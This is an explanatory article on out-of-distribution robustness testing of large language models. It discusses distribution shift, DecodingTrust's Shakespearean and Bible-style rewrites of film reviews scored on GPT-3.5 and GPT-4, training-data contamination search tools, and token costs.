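# Out-of-distribution robustness testing of large language models and what it costs

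## What is out-of-distribution testing of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words likely to follow it. With suitable training, it can answer questions, sort documents or write code in the same way. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing checks whether the model still works on inputs markedly unlike the text it learned from. The input may be a passage in a rare style, a question about events after the end of training, or a familiar puzzle with one rule changed. Developers cannot foresee everything users will type, and a good score on familiar material does not show how well the model will handle unfamiliar inputs.

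*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can tell if a film review is favourable after a program has rewritten it in the style of Shakespeare. One review says in plain English that "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" with anyone who has known family trauma. In the rewritten version, the film's raw emotions touch "any man that ever hath been afeard of his own family". A person who judges the first version correctly will probably judge the second correctly too. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks whether the same is true of a model.

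### What a model learns from

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned grammar, facts and habits of style, roughly to the extent that the text contained them. A second stage usually follows. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Wang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer the model towards following instructions.

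The training distribution is the range of texts a model learned from and how often each kind appeared. Frequency matters as much as range. Any large collection of web pages surely includes Shakespeare's plays, for example, but modern film reviews in Shakespearean English must be very rare.

Most commercial developers keep their training distribution secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, discloses its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data used in the first and longest stage of training the institute's models. The team collected about 9.3 trillion tokens and trained on a mixture of about 5.9 trillion.

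| Source | Share of text collected | Share of text used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.56% |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 0.2% | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The two columns differ because the developers chose the proportions. For instance, they raised the share of code more than fourfold by repeating some of it. They also filtered the web pages and PDFs to keep only English, so a film review in French lies much further from this distribution than one in English. The right-hand column covers only one stage of Olmo 3's training. The developers then trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents, and then on example answers, pairs of better and worse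 answers, and problems with rewards for success. An input could be common in one stage and absent from the others.

### Why a high score may not carry over

An ordinary, or in-distribution, test draws its questions from much the same kind of source as the training examples. A model can do well on such a test by relying on spurious correlations, which are superficial patterns that happen to go along with the right answer in the training data. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count this reliance among the most significant causes of failure. One of their examples is a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" appear so often in the contradicting pairs that a model can score well by looking for them. They also note that a model may learn to associate a writing style with a label.

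Suppose a model has learned to call reviews favourable when they contain certain phrases that critics use in praise. On plain reviews by similar critics, it gets the same score as a model that understands what each sentence means. The two models' scores differ only on the Shakespearean version, which removes those phrases but keeps the verdict.

If X is an input and Y is its correct answer, P(X, Y) is how often the two occur together. A distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between training and testing. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X), the shift can come from either factor. In what Kumar and Mishra call covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers does not. For example, a favourable review is still favourable when rewritten in Elizabethan English. In concept shift, the rule changes. For example, the question "Who is the pope?" has a different correct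 answer after a papal election.

Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs shift in a way that nobody designed to fool it. The simplest way to measure it is to produce a variant of each original test sentence, run the model on both sets, and subtract its accuracy on the variants from its accuracy on the originals. Wang and colleagues did this with 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review snippets labeled "positive" or "negative".

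Both accuracies should be reported along with the drop between them, because a model that guesses at random gets about half of the sentences right in either style, so its drop is near zero. The variant must also keep the meaning of the original. In the example above, family trauma has turned into fear of one's family, which doesn't change the verdict, but a clumsier rewriting might. A small drop can also make a model seem more robust than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, points out that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and yet fail when goals or hidden assumptions shift.

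### Inputs meant to fool, and inputs the model should notice

OOD robustness differs from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs crafted to make the model fail, although the changes to the text can look identical. Wang and colleagues misspelled words in both kinds of test but picked the words differently. For the OOD test, a program scattered misspellings at a preset rate, regardless of how any model would respond. For the adversarial test, they used several attack methods, including one that puts typing errors into the words that matter most to the answer and another that replaces the most important words with synonyms. Each method searches for a change that flips the model's answer but leaves the meaning the same to a human reader.

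An adversarial score approximates a model's worst-case performance, within the limits of the search, while an OOD score averages its performance over an unfamiliar kind of input. A model could handle nearly all Shakespearean reviews and still reliably fail when a few particular synonyms are used. Attackers often cannot search on the target model itself. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their strongest attacks on three smaller open models and then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting sentences.

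*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods that improve robustness to adversarial attacks also improve robustness to OOD text, and vice versa. The study tried two methods on three open models. One, designed for attacks, has a model inspect and clean the input in steps before answering. The other, designed for OOD text, has a model rewrite an unusual input to resemble ordinary ones. Improvements carried over only to a limited extent. Adversarial and OOD scores were uncorrelated in Llama 2 7B, negatively correlated in Llama 2 13B and positively correlated in Mixtral. The OOD data consisted of only 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases, so the signs of these correlations are not very reliable, but the results don't support using either score as a substitute for the other.

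OOD detection is the separate skill of noticing that an input is unusual. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), defines it as identifying inputs, tasks or situations far from the training distribution or from the model's intended use. The survey treats detection as part of OOD robustness, but it helps to distinguish the two because a model can have either without the other. One model might flag every Shakespearean review as strange and decline to judge any of them, while another might label them all correctly without giving any sign that they were unusual. For these reviews, a correct label is better than a refusal. But "I don't know" may be the best answer to a question about an event that took place after training, so tests with such questions reward something close to detection.

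### Prompts, tokens and the bill

A user gives a general-purpose model a task by describing it in a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the item, with no solved examples. For the film review, it would tell the model to answer "positive" or "negative" and then give the review. A few-shot prompt also includes several demonstrations, which are other reviews with their correct labels. Demonstrations don't change the model's parameters and affect only the answer to that prompt. A tester can introduce a shift through the demonstrations as well as the review, for example by pairing Shakespearean demonstrations with a plain review, or the reverse.

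Small settings also affect the score. For classification, Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero so that the same prompt would produce nearly the same answer each time. They capped answers at 20 tokens and, by default, counted a refusal or a label that was not permitted as an error.

Users also pay by the token. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, shows the string "ChatGPT is great!" splitting into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words, though the count varies with the model, the spelling and the language. Archaic spellings may well split into more tokens than modern ones, which would make the Shakespearean review slightly more expensive to send.

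Providers usually charge different prices for prompt tokens, which the user sends, and completion tokens, which the model produces. Leaving aside discounts for input that the provider has recently processed, the bill for one request is:

cost = (prompt tokens × input price) + (completion tokens × output price)

When a model gives a one-word verdict on a film review, most of the cost comes from the prompt, and demonstrations quickly make the prompt longer. An instruction of 30 words and a review of 17 come to roughly 63 tokens. Eight demonstrations about as long as the review, each with its label, add about 190 more. That makes the prompt four times as long, and the tester sends the demonstrations again with every item in the test. With reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, the output can cost more than the prompt. The tokens they use for that work do not appear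 in the answer, but OpenAI bills them as output, so even a one-word reply may be expensive.

### From task training to general models

OOD testing is older than chat models and used to work differently. Researchers fine-tuned a model, which means they continued its training on a labelled dataset for one task, usually adjusting all its parameters. They might fine-tune it on film reviews and then test it on reviews of kitchen appliances. Anyone could inspect the film reviews, so researchers had a definite set of text to compare the new reviews against.

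Today's general models mostly receive the task in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues contrast the older practice of tuning every parameter with zero-shot and few-shot use, or with light tuning of a small share of the parameters. Yang and colleagues describe an early example in which ChatGPT and other models received product reviews and medical diagnosis problems without fine-tuning or demonstrations. This saves a lot of labour. But test data must now differ from all of a model's training data to count as out-of-distribution, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for models trained on so much text.

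Training on broad data has not removed the need for out-of-distribution testing. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes even modern models as often brittle on data unlike their training data. The shift can be as ordinary as a change in what people ask, which Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They grouped real English prompts from 2023 and 2024 by date, type of user and place. They then fine-tuned one model on prompts from one group, such as Tokyo, and another on prompts from a second group, such as California. They tested both models on prompts from the second group, and a third model judged which answers were better.

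Across 192 such pairings, the model with the mismatched training lost 73 percent of the comparisons on average, while equally good models would each lose at most half. This figure is how often the model lost, and its accuracy could have fallen by much less. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. Still, the mismatched models lost this often without anyone trying to make them fail.

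### DecodingTrust

The study that supplied the Shakespearean review is also an unusually detailed record of what a large test of this kind involves. Its nineteen researchers were led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and included colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety, Microsoft and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. They tested two fixed versions of OpenAI's models from March of that year, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, so that later updates could not alter the results. OOD robustness was one of eight subjects, alongside toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, misleading demonstrations, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. The OOD section had three parts, covering unfamiliar styles, events after training, and demonstrations unlike the test item. An appendix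 gives the size of the datasets and the estimated cost of running them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down the GPT-3.5 version on 13 September 2024 and the GPT-4 version on 26 March 2026, so the scores describe 2023 models, and anyone repeating the test will generally have to use a different model.

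## How can an input be called out-of-distribution when the training data are secret?

An out-of-distribution test needs situations that were absent from the model's training data. Outsiders do not know which situations those are when the data are secret, so they choose test inputs based on a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on film reviews in Shakespearean English, but only OpenAI knows whether the training data included such reviews, a limitation they acknowledge in *DecodingTrust*. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new kinds of text, uses "assumed shift" for studies that take a difference between training and test data for granted. Some of those studies had no access to the training data, while others had access but did not analyse the difference in any depth.

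### What the definition says

With P(X, Y) again standing for how often an input and its correct answer occur together, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call a test set in-distribution if P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y) and out-of-distribution if the two sides differ. Since the inputs and the rule linking them to answers can each change or stay the same, there are four possible cases:

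| Case | P(X), the inputs | P(Y given X), the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Same | Same | More film reviews by the same critics |
| Covariate shift | Different | Same | The same verdicts, written as tweets |
| Concept shift | Same | Different | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara |
| Full shift | Different | Different | A model that predicts the next word of English is tested on Dutch |

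The mascara example comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which calls concept shift "label shift". The paper also explains that stating the product in the input removes the conflict. "Mascara review: it doesn't run" and "Software review: it doesn't run" are different inputs, each with one correct answer, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift at most. A prompt instruction that tells a model which task to perform does much the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that for language models the scoring rule is also part of the distribution. A model that answers "favourable" will fail a test that accepts only "positive", even if it identifies the sentiment of every review correctly.

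Taken literally, the definition would count every test set as out-of-distribution, because two real collections of text never match exactly. At the other extreme, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. They conclude that a tester has to state which types and degrees of shift the test covers.

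The definition also applies to collections, not single inputs. A single Shakespearean review can be more or less probable under a distribution, but it can't differ from one. People who call a single review OOD mean that reviews like it were very rare in whatever data they are comparing it with.

### Out of which distribution?

An input to a language model can be compared with at least three things: the pretraining data, any fine-tuning data, and the demonstrations in the prompt. *DecodingTrust* contains the quiz question "Which of the following is NOT supervised learning?" This question is probably ordinary relative to the pretraining data, because machine-learning quizzes are very common online. It is far outside the fine-tuning data of a model tuned only on film reviews. Whether it is unusual relative to the prompt depends on the rest of the prompt. It fits in among other machine-learning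 questions but stands out among questions about the week's news. Wang and colleagues placed questions of this kind before news questions and called them OOD demonstrations for that reason, regardless of what was in the models' training data.

Testers can read the fine-tuning data and the demonstrations, so they can easily check a claim that an input is out-of-distribution relative to either. Commercial developers withhold their pretraining data, however, and most out-of-distribution claims about general models concern that data, so testers rely on substitutes for it.

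### What testers use instead

Testers who can't see the training data can instead judge an input by how rare its style seems. Wang and colleagues treated tweets as "less OOD" because the Internet is full of them, and Shakespearean, biblical and Romantic styles as OOD because few sources use them and they diverge from modern language. This method may misclassify inputs because it assumes that the training text resembles what the tester thinks people write, even though developers filter and reweight the text they collect.

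*Chronologic* (2026) tested how well language models represent the past and found that the results depended heavily on the training text. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, led every category when the test scored the probabilities that models assigned to candidate answers. Models trained mainly on recent text could fall below random guessing on some tasks because they gave higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic period ones. When the models wrote freely, a version of Talkie tuned to follow instructions missed the target date by 12.6 years on average, while Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, missed it by 84.2 years. Yet Qwen scored 50.2 on the knowledge questions and Talkie only 22.6. A model's training data can thus cover a period well as subject matter but poorly as a style.

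A less subjective method is to treat questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff as OOD. This assumes that the developer's stated cutoff is accurate and that the model cannot work out the answers from older knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that the GPT models could readily infer some of the answers.

Another approach is to alter source items with a program. Each variant is almost certainly a string that no model has seen, though it may not be a new kind of text. For example, a program can add misspellings to film reviews, but misspelled reviews are already common on the web. If the model learned the source item and its label in training, it may also recognise the variant and recall the answer.

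Testers can also measure distance from a dataset they do have. Wang and colleagues used SST-2, a collection of plain film-review snippets, as their "base in-distribution dataset" and compared every variant with it. Zhang and colleagues express the general idea as 0 < d(P′, P) ≤ η, where P is the original distribution, P′ the shifted one, d a measure of distance and η the largest distance allowed. This comparison validly shows how far the variants are from SST-2, but not how far they are from the model's training data, because nobody has compared SST-2 with that data. If a model was trained on more tweets than polished reviews, tweets would be closer to its training distribution than SST-2 is.

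The problem is at least as bad for models that take pictures as well as text. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the traditional method, testing on categories absent from training, "empirically unverifiable" for such models. The team instead used several models trained to match pictures with captions. An object counted as OOD if these models connected it only weakly with its name, and as hard OOD if the models agreed. People then checked the results. For open models, the team also compared the test set with the training data and found negligible overlap in meaning. Without this comparison, the method would be close to circular, since pictures chosen because some models struggle with them will probably trouble other models too, whether or not they are rare.

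### Training a model on known text

A more reliable method is to train a model from scratch on known text. *At the Edge of Understanding* does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The researchers trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of the stories. They expected GPT-4's stories to contain no typing errors, so the small model should have had "essentially zero exposure" to them. They then altered a chosen share of the words in each test story, putting one error in each without changing its length.

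They also made each token a single character. With longer tokens, a misspelled word often splits differently from the correct one, so they would not have known whether the model was responding to the misspelling or to the new split.

To see how the model processed the altered stories, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network trained to rebuild the numbers inside the model at a given layer from a short list of "features", each of which should represent a recurring pattern. Its training penalises both poor rebuilding and the use of many features. The numbers for an unfamiliar input should therefore need more features, be rebuilt badly, or both.

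The number of active features rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelled words. When every word contained an error, the sixth of the model's eight layers used nearly 30 percent more features than for clean text. The researchers also combined the two signs of unfamiliarity in an "energy score":

energy = (rebuilding error ÷ typical rebuilding error) + sum over features of z × log((1 − p) / p)

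Here z is how strongly a feature is active and p is how often it was active on the training text. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing, since log(1) = 0. One that was active 1 percent of the time has its strength multiplied by about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Clean stories had a mean energy of 527.9, which rose to 568.7 when half the words had errors. With errors in only a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training text.

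This is good evidence that text can be more or less out-of-distribution, but the claim that typos were new depends on how reliably GPT-4 spells. The autoencoder was also trained on the same clean stories as the model, so some of the extra features may result from the autoencoder not being trained on typos. More importantly, a 25-million-parameter model trained only on children's stories is very different from a commercial system.

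Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle on a larger scale in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. They also restricted the vocabulary of its instruction training to words from historical documents, to keep out modern language. If the filtering worked, anything that happened in 1913 or later should be new to the model. The team wrote a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check whether the model knows about events after its cutoff. Controlling the training data this way leaves a small corpus, and Olmo 3's main training stage used about a hundred times as many tokens.

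### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes the training data, testers can search them for the test items. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that works at the scale of a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find them in a few steps, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

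*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this engine to compare a model's answers with its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the system searches all 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and displays the documents they come from. Searching for matches took about four and a half seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not prove the document caused the answer.

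*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the more relevant tool for test questions. It makes 46 terabytes of text searchable with an index compressed to 44 percent of the text's size. To check a test item, the program cuts it into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculates the share that appear anywhere in the corpus. An item counts as clean if the share is below 20 percent, dirty if it is 80 percent or more, and suspicious in between. Of 24 widely used benchmarks, 12 had a non-trivial share of contaminated items. For SQuAD, a reading test, that share reached 40 percent in one corpus. However, the program checked only the passages in reading tests, not the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. A dirty SQuAD item therefore means only that the model may have read the passage before, not necessarily the question.

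Exact search also misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which seldom contain a renamed variable, but did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), the most recent successor in this line, addresses that weakness. It represents words as lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, so that a search also returns phrases with words replaced, added or removed. The number of possible variations grows exponentially with the length of the query, but most never occur in real text, and the program discards those as it searches. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and finds contaminated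 test items that exact search misses. Users must still decide what counts as a match. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62, and whether that is close enough depends on the question.

None of these tools can search GPT-4's training data. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, searches the web instead, on the assumption that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. Finding a question online is reasonable evidence of contamination, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that the question is new, since developers may also train on licensed books, private records or text written by other models.

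### Old problems in new words

Contamination can make an OOD label wrong, because the model may have trained on the test item or a close equivalent. Developers usually remove training passages that share long strings with known tests, but this can miss "semantic duplicates", which restate a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data into numerical representations of meaning, found the passages closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates.

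The team found at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 percent of the duplicates. The team also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have since corrected that error.

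The figure for MBPP needs careful interpretation. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code is bound to contain one. The judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs in a check against human labels. At that rate, comparing an exercise with 100 unrelated passages would produce about five false matches, so the team rechecked the flagged pairs with a stronger model. But the search covered little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

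They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those items and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. The gain on unseen items was still 10 to 11 points at a duplication rate like the one they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000. Scores on a related detective-story test did not improve, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test from the start, which could have hidden a small gain. A tester who searches for each item in an OOD test and finds nothing may therefore still be using a test whose general pattern the model has learned in training.

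An input can also stop being out-of-distribution for newer models. Wang and colleagues published the *DecodingTrust* data online in 2023, so any model trained since then may have had the Shakespearean film reviews in its training data.

### Is anything new to a model trained on the web?

Given these findings, one could object more generally that a model trained on much of the web has been exposed to nearly everything, so the distinction between in- and out-of-distribution inputs no longer means much. Zhang and colleagues observe that pretraining already covers a vast range of situations. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), a study of detecting unusual inputs, calls that boundary blurry for models trained on such broad data.

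The objection is right that a sharp boundary is hard to defend. But a type of text that appears once in a billion documents has had much less influence on a model than one that appears in every tenth, even though both are in the training data. Typing errors, for example, are common on the web, but *At the Edge of Understanding* found that they hurt large models too. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 82.1 percent on clean questions, 74.9 percent with errors in 5 percent of the words and 68.8 percent with errors in 75 percent. Web text rarely has errors in three words out of four, so the heavily altered questions were unusual in how many errors they had, if not in the kind of error. But more than half of the loss came with the first 5 percent, which suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of how far an input is from the training data.

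Treating shift as a matter of degree also lets testers study closed models. They cannot measure how far an input lies from the training data, but they can increase one change in steps and see how the score changes. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale by producing a milder and a stronger version of each literary style. This approach still assumes that a stronger change moves the text further from the training data, but that is a much weaker assumption than that the model has never seen such text.

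Secret training data make good results harder to interpret than bad ones. If a model misclassifies Shakespearean reviews that people find easy, its users face that weakness whatever the training data contained. If it classifies them correctly, it may have handled unfamiliar text well or it may have been trained on plenty of similar text, and we can't tell which from the score without seeing the training data.

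## What happens when the wording or the examples are unfamiliar?

To test unfamiliar styles, Wang and colleagues made ten altered copies of the 872 film-review sentences in SST-2 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label every sentence "positive" or "negative" without showing them any labelled examples. In the least familiar styles, GPT-4 made three times as many errors as on the originals, and GPT-3.5 got more than a third of the sentences wrong. The rewriting probably caused some of those errors, because nobody appears to have checked that each altered review still expressed the same opinion.

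### How the test altered 872 film reviews

Two of the ten copies change individual words but keep the sentence structure. For the first, a program adds everyday noise such as misspellings and extra spaces. Wang and colleagues took the settings from an earlier collection of language-model tests but raised the misspelling rate to 0.2. For the second, a program replaces modern words with Shakespearean ones, such as "do" with "doth", but does little to keep the grammar correct. One variant begins "the emotions art raw", although "art" belongs with "thou". The text is unusual, but Shakespeare didn't write like that, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model would struggle with his plays.

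For the other eight copies, a separate paraphrasing model rewrote whole sentences in the style of a tweet, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. It made two copies in each style, each with a different value of top-p, a setting that controls how freely a model chooses its words. In top-p sampling, the model keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then picks one of them at random.

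Suppose the candidates for the next word are "fun" (50 percent), "merry" (30 percent) and "bright" (20 percent). At p = 0, the program always chooses "fun". At p = 0.6, it chooses between "fun" and "merry", because "fun" alone does not reach 60 percent. Wang and colleagues expected p = 0 to stay closer to the meaning and p = 0.6 to produce a stronger style.

One review says that "the humor did n't quite engage this adult". In the milder Bible-style version, the humor "did not quite entice this adult", which is still clearly a complaint. The stronger version ends "that the quench not yet engaged this adult", which hardly makes sense.

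The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model labelled correctly, for a selection of the copies:

| Version of the 872 sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65 | 94.38 |
| Misspellings and spacing | 87.39 | 93.81 |
| Shakespearean words | 83.26 | 92.66 |
| Tweet, p = 0.6 | 80.96 | 90.60 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 80.05 | 89.11 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 64.56 | 83.14 |
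| Bible, p = 0.6 | 63.07 | 83.14 |
| Poetry, p = 0.6 | 69.27 | 85.78 |

On the stronger Bible version, GPT-4 made 147 errors, up from 49 on the originals, and GPT-3.5 made 322, up from 99. GPT-4's lead in accuracy therefore grew from about 6 percentage points to 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is the more robust of the two, and it did make fewer additional errors. In relative terms, though, the models look more alike, since errors roughly tripled for both.

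The word-level changes did much less harm. GPT-4 classified 5 fewer sentences correctly with misspellings and spacing changes and 15 fewer with Shakespearean words, differences small enough that chance could matter. However, in *At the Edge of Understanding*, GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points on the MMLU exam when 5 percent of the words contained errors. The two studies used different models and misspelling methods, but the task probably matters too. A film review often contains several words that point to the same verdict, while an exam question can depend on a single technical term.

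A higher top-p did not always make the task harder. Raising p from 0 to 0.6 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on Shakespeare by more than 15 points, but its accuracy on poetry rose slightly, from 68.58 to 69.27 percent. GPT-4's score on poetry also barely changed. Top-p is therefore not a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that less common styles lower scores more, citing the 7-point gap between GPT-4's scores on reviews rewritten as tweets and as Bible verses. The gap fits that explanation, but it could also arise because the paraphrasing model garbled more reviews when imitating the Bible than when imitating tweets.

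### Does a rewritten review keep its verdict?

The scoring assumes that each variant has the same correct label as its source item. Wang and colleagues describe their paraphrasing methods as preserving meaning, but they don't mention a check by human readers in their account of the style test or in the appendix of examples. The examples give some reason to doubt that meaning is preserved. In the stronger Shakespearean version of the review about family trauma, the family has "been maimed", though the review's verdict stays the same. In another example, the verdict seems to reverse. "You wo n't not like roger", which means that the viewer will like Roger, becomes "Ye won't like roger" in the style of Romantic poetry. A model that classifies the second sentence correctly would be marked wrong if the label came from the first.

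That example may be misprinted. The same list gives another "original" review as "it frustrates and yet oddly liketh", which is not plain modern English. Some of the "originals" may therefore be altered text, and the real review of Roger may have been negative from the start. The example illustrates well how a rewriting can go wrong, but it is weak evidence that this one did.

Programs that generate adversarial tests often use a second model to judge whether an altered sentence is still valid. Researchers counted every wrong answer on these tests as an error by the attacked model. Morris (2020) argues in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that the fault may instead lie with the second model, which can approve a sentence it should have rejected. The style test has a similar weakness because it uses a second model to write the variants.

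Rewriting a sentence can also remove the opinion it expresses without reversing it. For example, it is hard to say whether a sentence about a quench that has not yet engaged an adult is positive or negative. A model could reasonably answer "neutral", but the style test would count this as an error because it accepted only two answers. *DynaSent* (2020), a dataset for testing judgements of sentiment, includes a "neutral" label because not every text is positive or negative.

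We can estimate how much damage it would take to explain the results. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original reviews and f the share of variants whose verdict has reversed. If the new style gave the model no trouble at all, its score on the variants would be:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × f

The first term covers the intact variants, and the second covers the reversed ones, on which the model gets credit only when it misreads the sentence. With a = 0.9438, a score of 0.8314 requires f to be about 0.127, or roughly one in eight. If that share of the stronger Bible variants had reversed the sentence's verdict, that alone would explain GPT-4's whole drop. If the damaged variants had instead lost their verdict and GPT-4 guessed at random on them, about one in four would have to be damaged to explain the drop.

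Damage on that scale would explain only part of GPT-3.5's drop. The two models judged the same sentences, and with one in eight reversed, GPT-3.5 would have scored about 79 percent, but it scored 63. The remaining drop, around 16 of the 26 points it lost, most likely reflects difficulty with the style. This estimate assumes that the damaged sentences affected both models in the same way. They may not have, because GPT-3.5 may have refused to label some nonsensical reviews, or called them neutral, where GPT-4 guessed and was sometimes right.

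Tweets are common online, so their style should not be very unfamiliar to GPT-4, yet its accuracy fell by about 4 points on both tweet versions. Some of that loss may come from the rewriting process. If rewriting caused a similar loss on the Bible versions, it would account for about a third of GPT-4's 11-point drop there, but the paraphrasing model may well have made more mistakes in the rarer style.

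A simple, direct check would be to have several readers label a random sample of the variants without seeing the originals or their labels. The testers could then discard variants on which the readers disagreed with the original label or with one another, and compare the models' accuracy with the readers' accuracy on the rest. Without this check, the style scores reflect both a model's difficulty with unfamiliar English and the paraphrasing model's mistakes.

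### Demonstrations in another style

A demonstration can also be unfamiliar, or at least unlike the item that follows it. To test this, Wang and colleagues put eight labelled reviews from SST-2's training set before each test sentence. In one condition the demonstrations were plain reviews. In the other, the same paraphrasing method had rewritten them in the style of the test sentence. All the rewriting used p = 0.6, and the team ran three trials with different demonstrations. The table shows the average accuracy for the three rarer styles, in percent:

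| Model and style | No demonstrations | Plain demonstrations | Matching demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Shakespeare | 64.56 | 67.70 | 74.20 |
| GPT-3.5, Bible | 63.07 | 64.95 | 71.29 |
| GPT-3.5, poetry | 69.27 | 72.28 | 78.94 |
| GPT-4, Shakespeare | 83.14 | 86.77 | 87.73 |
| GPT-4, Bible | 83.14 | 83.22 | 84.63 |
| GPT-4, poetry | 85.78 | 87.96 | 89.18 |

Demonstrations in the wrong style did not lower either model's average accuracy. Plain reviews helped a little in nearly every case, although GPT-4 gained less than a tenth of a point on the Bible versions. Matching demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's score 6 to 7 points above its score with plain ones, and GPT-4's by only 1 to 1.4 points. On tweets, plain and matching demonstrations gave almost the same results for both models.

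These gains also help to distinguish the models' mistakes from errors caused by damaged reviews, because demonstrations cannot restore an opinion that the rewriting removed. Eight matching demonstrations raised GPT-4's accuracy on the Shakespearean reviews by 4.6 points, while eight plain demonstrations raised its accuracy on the original reviews by only 1.5. The difference of about 3 points suggests that the style caused some of GPT-4's errors and that the examples helped to correct them. The examples might also have made GPT-4 more likely to choose one of the two permitted labels when a sentence was unclear.

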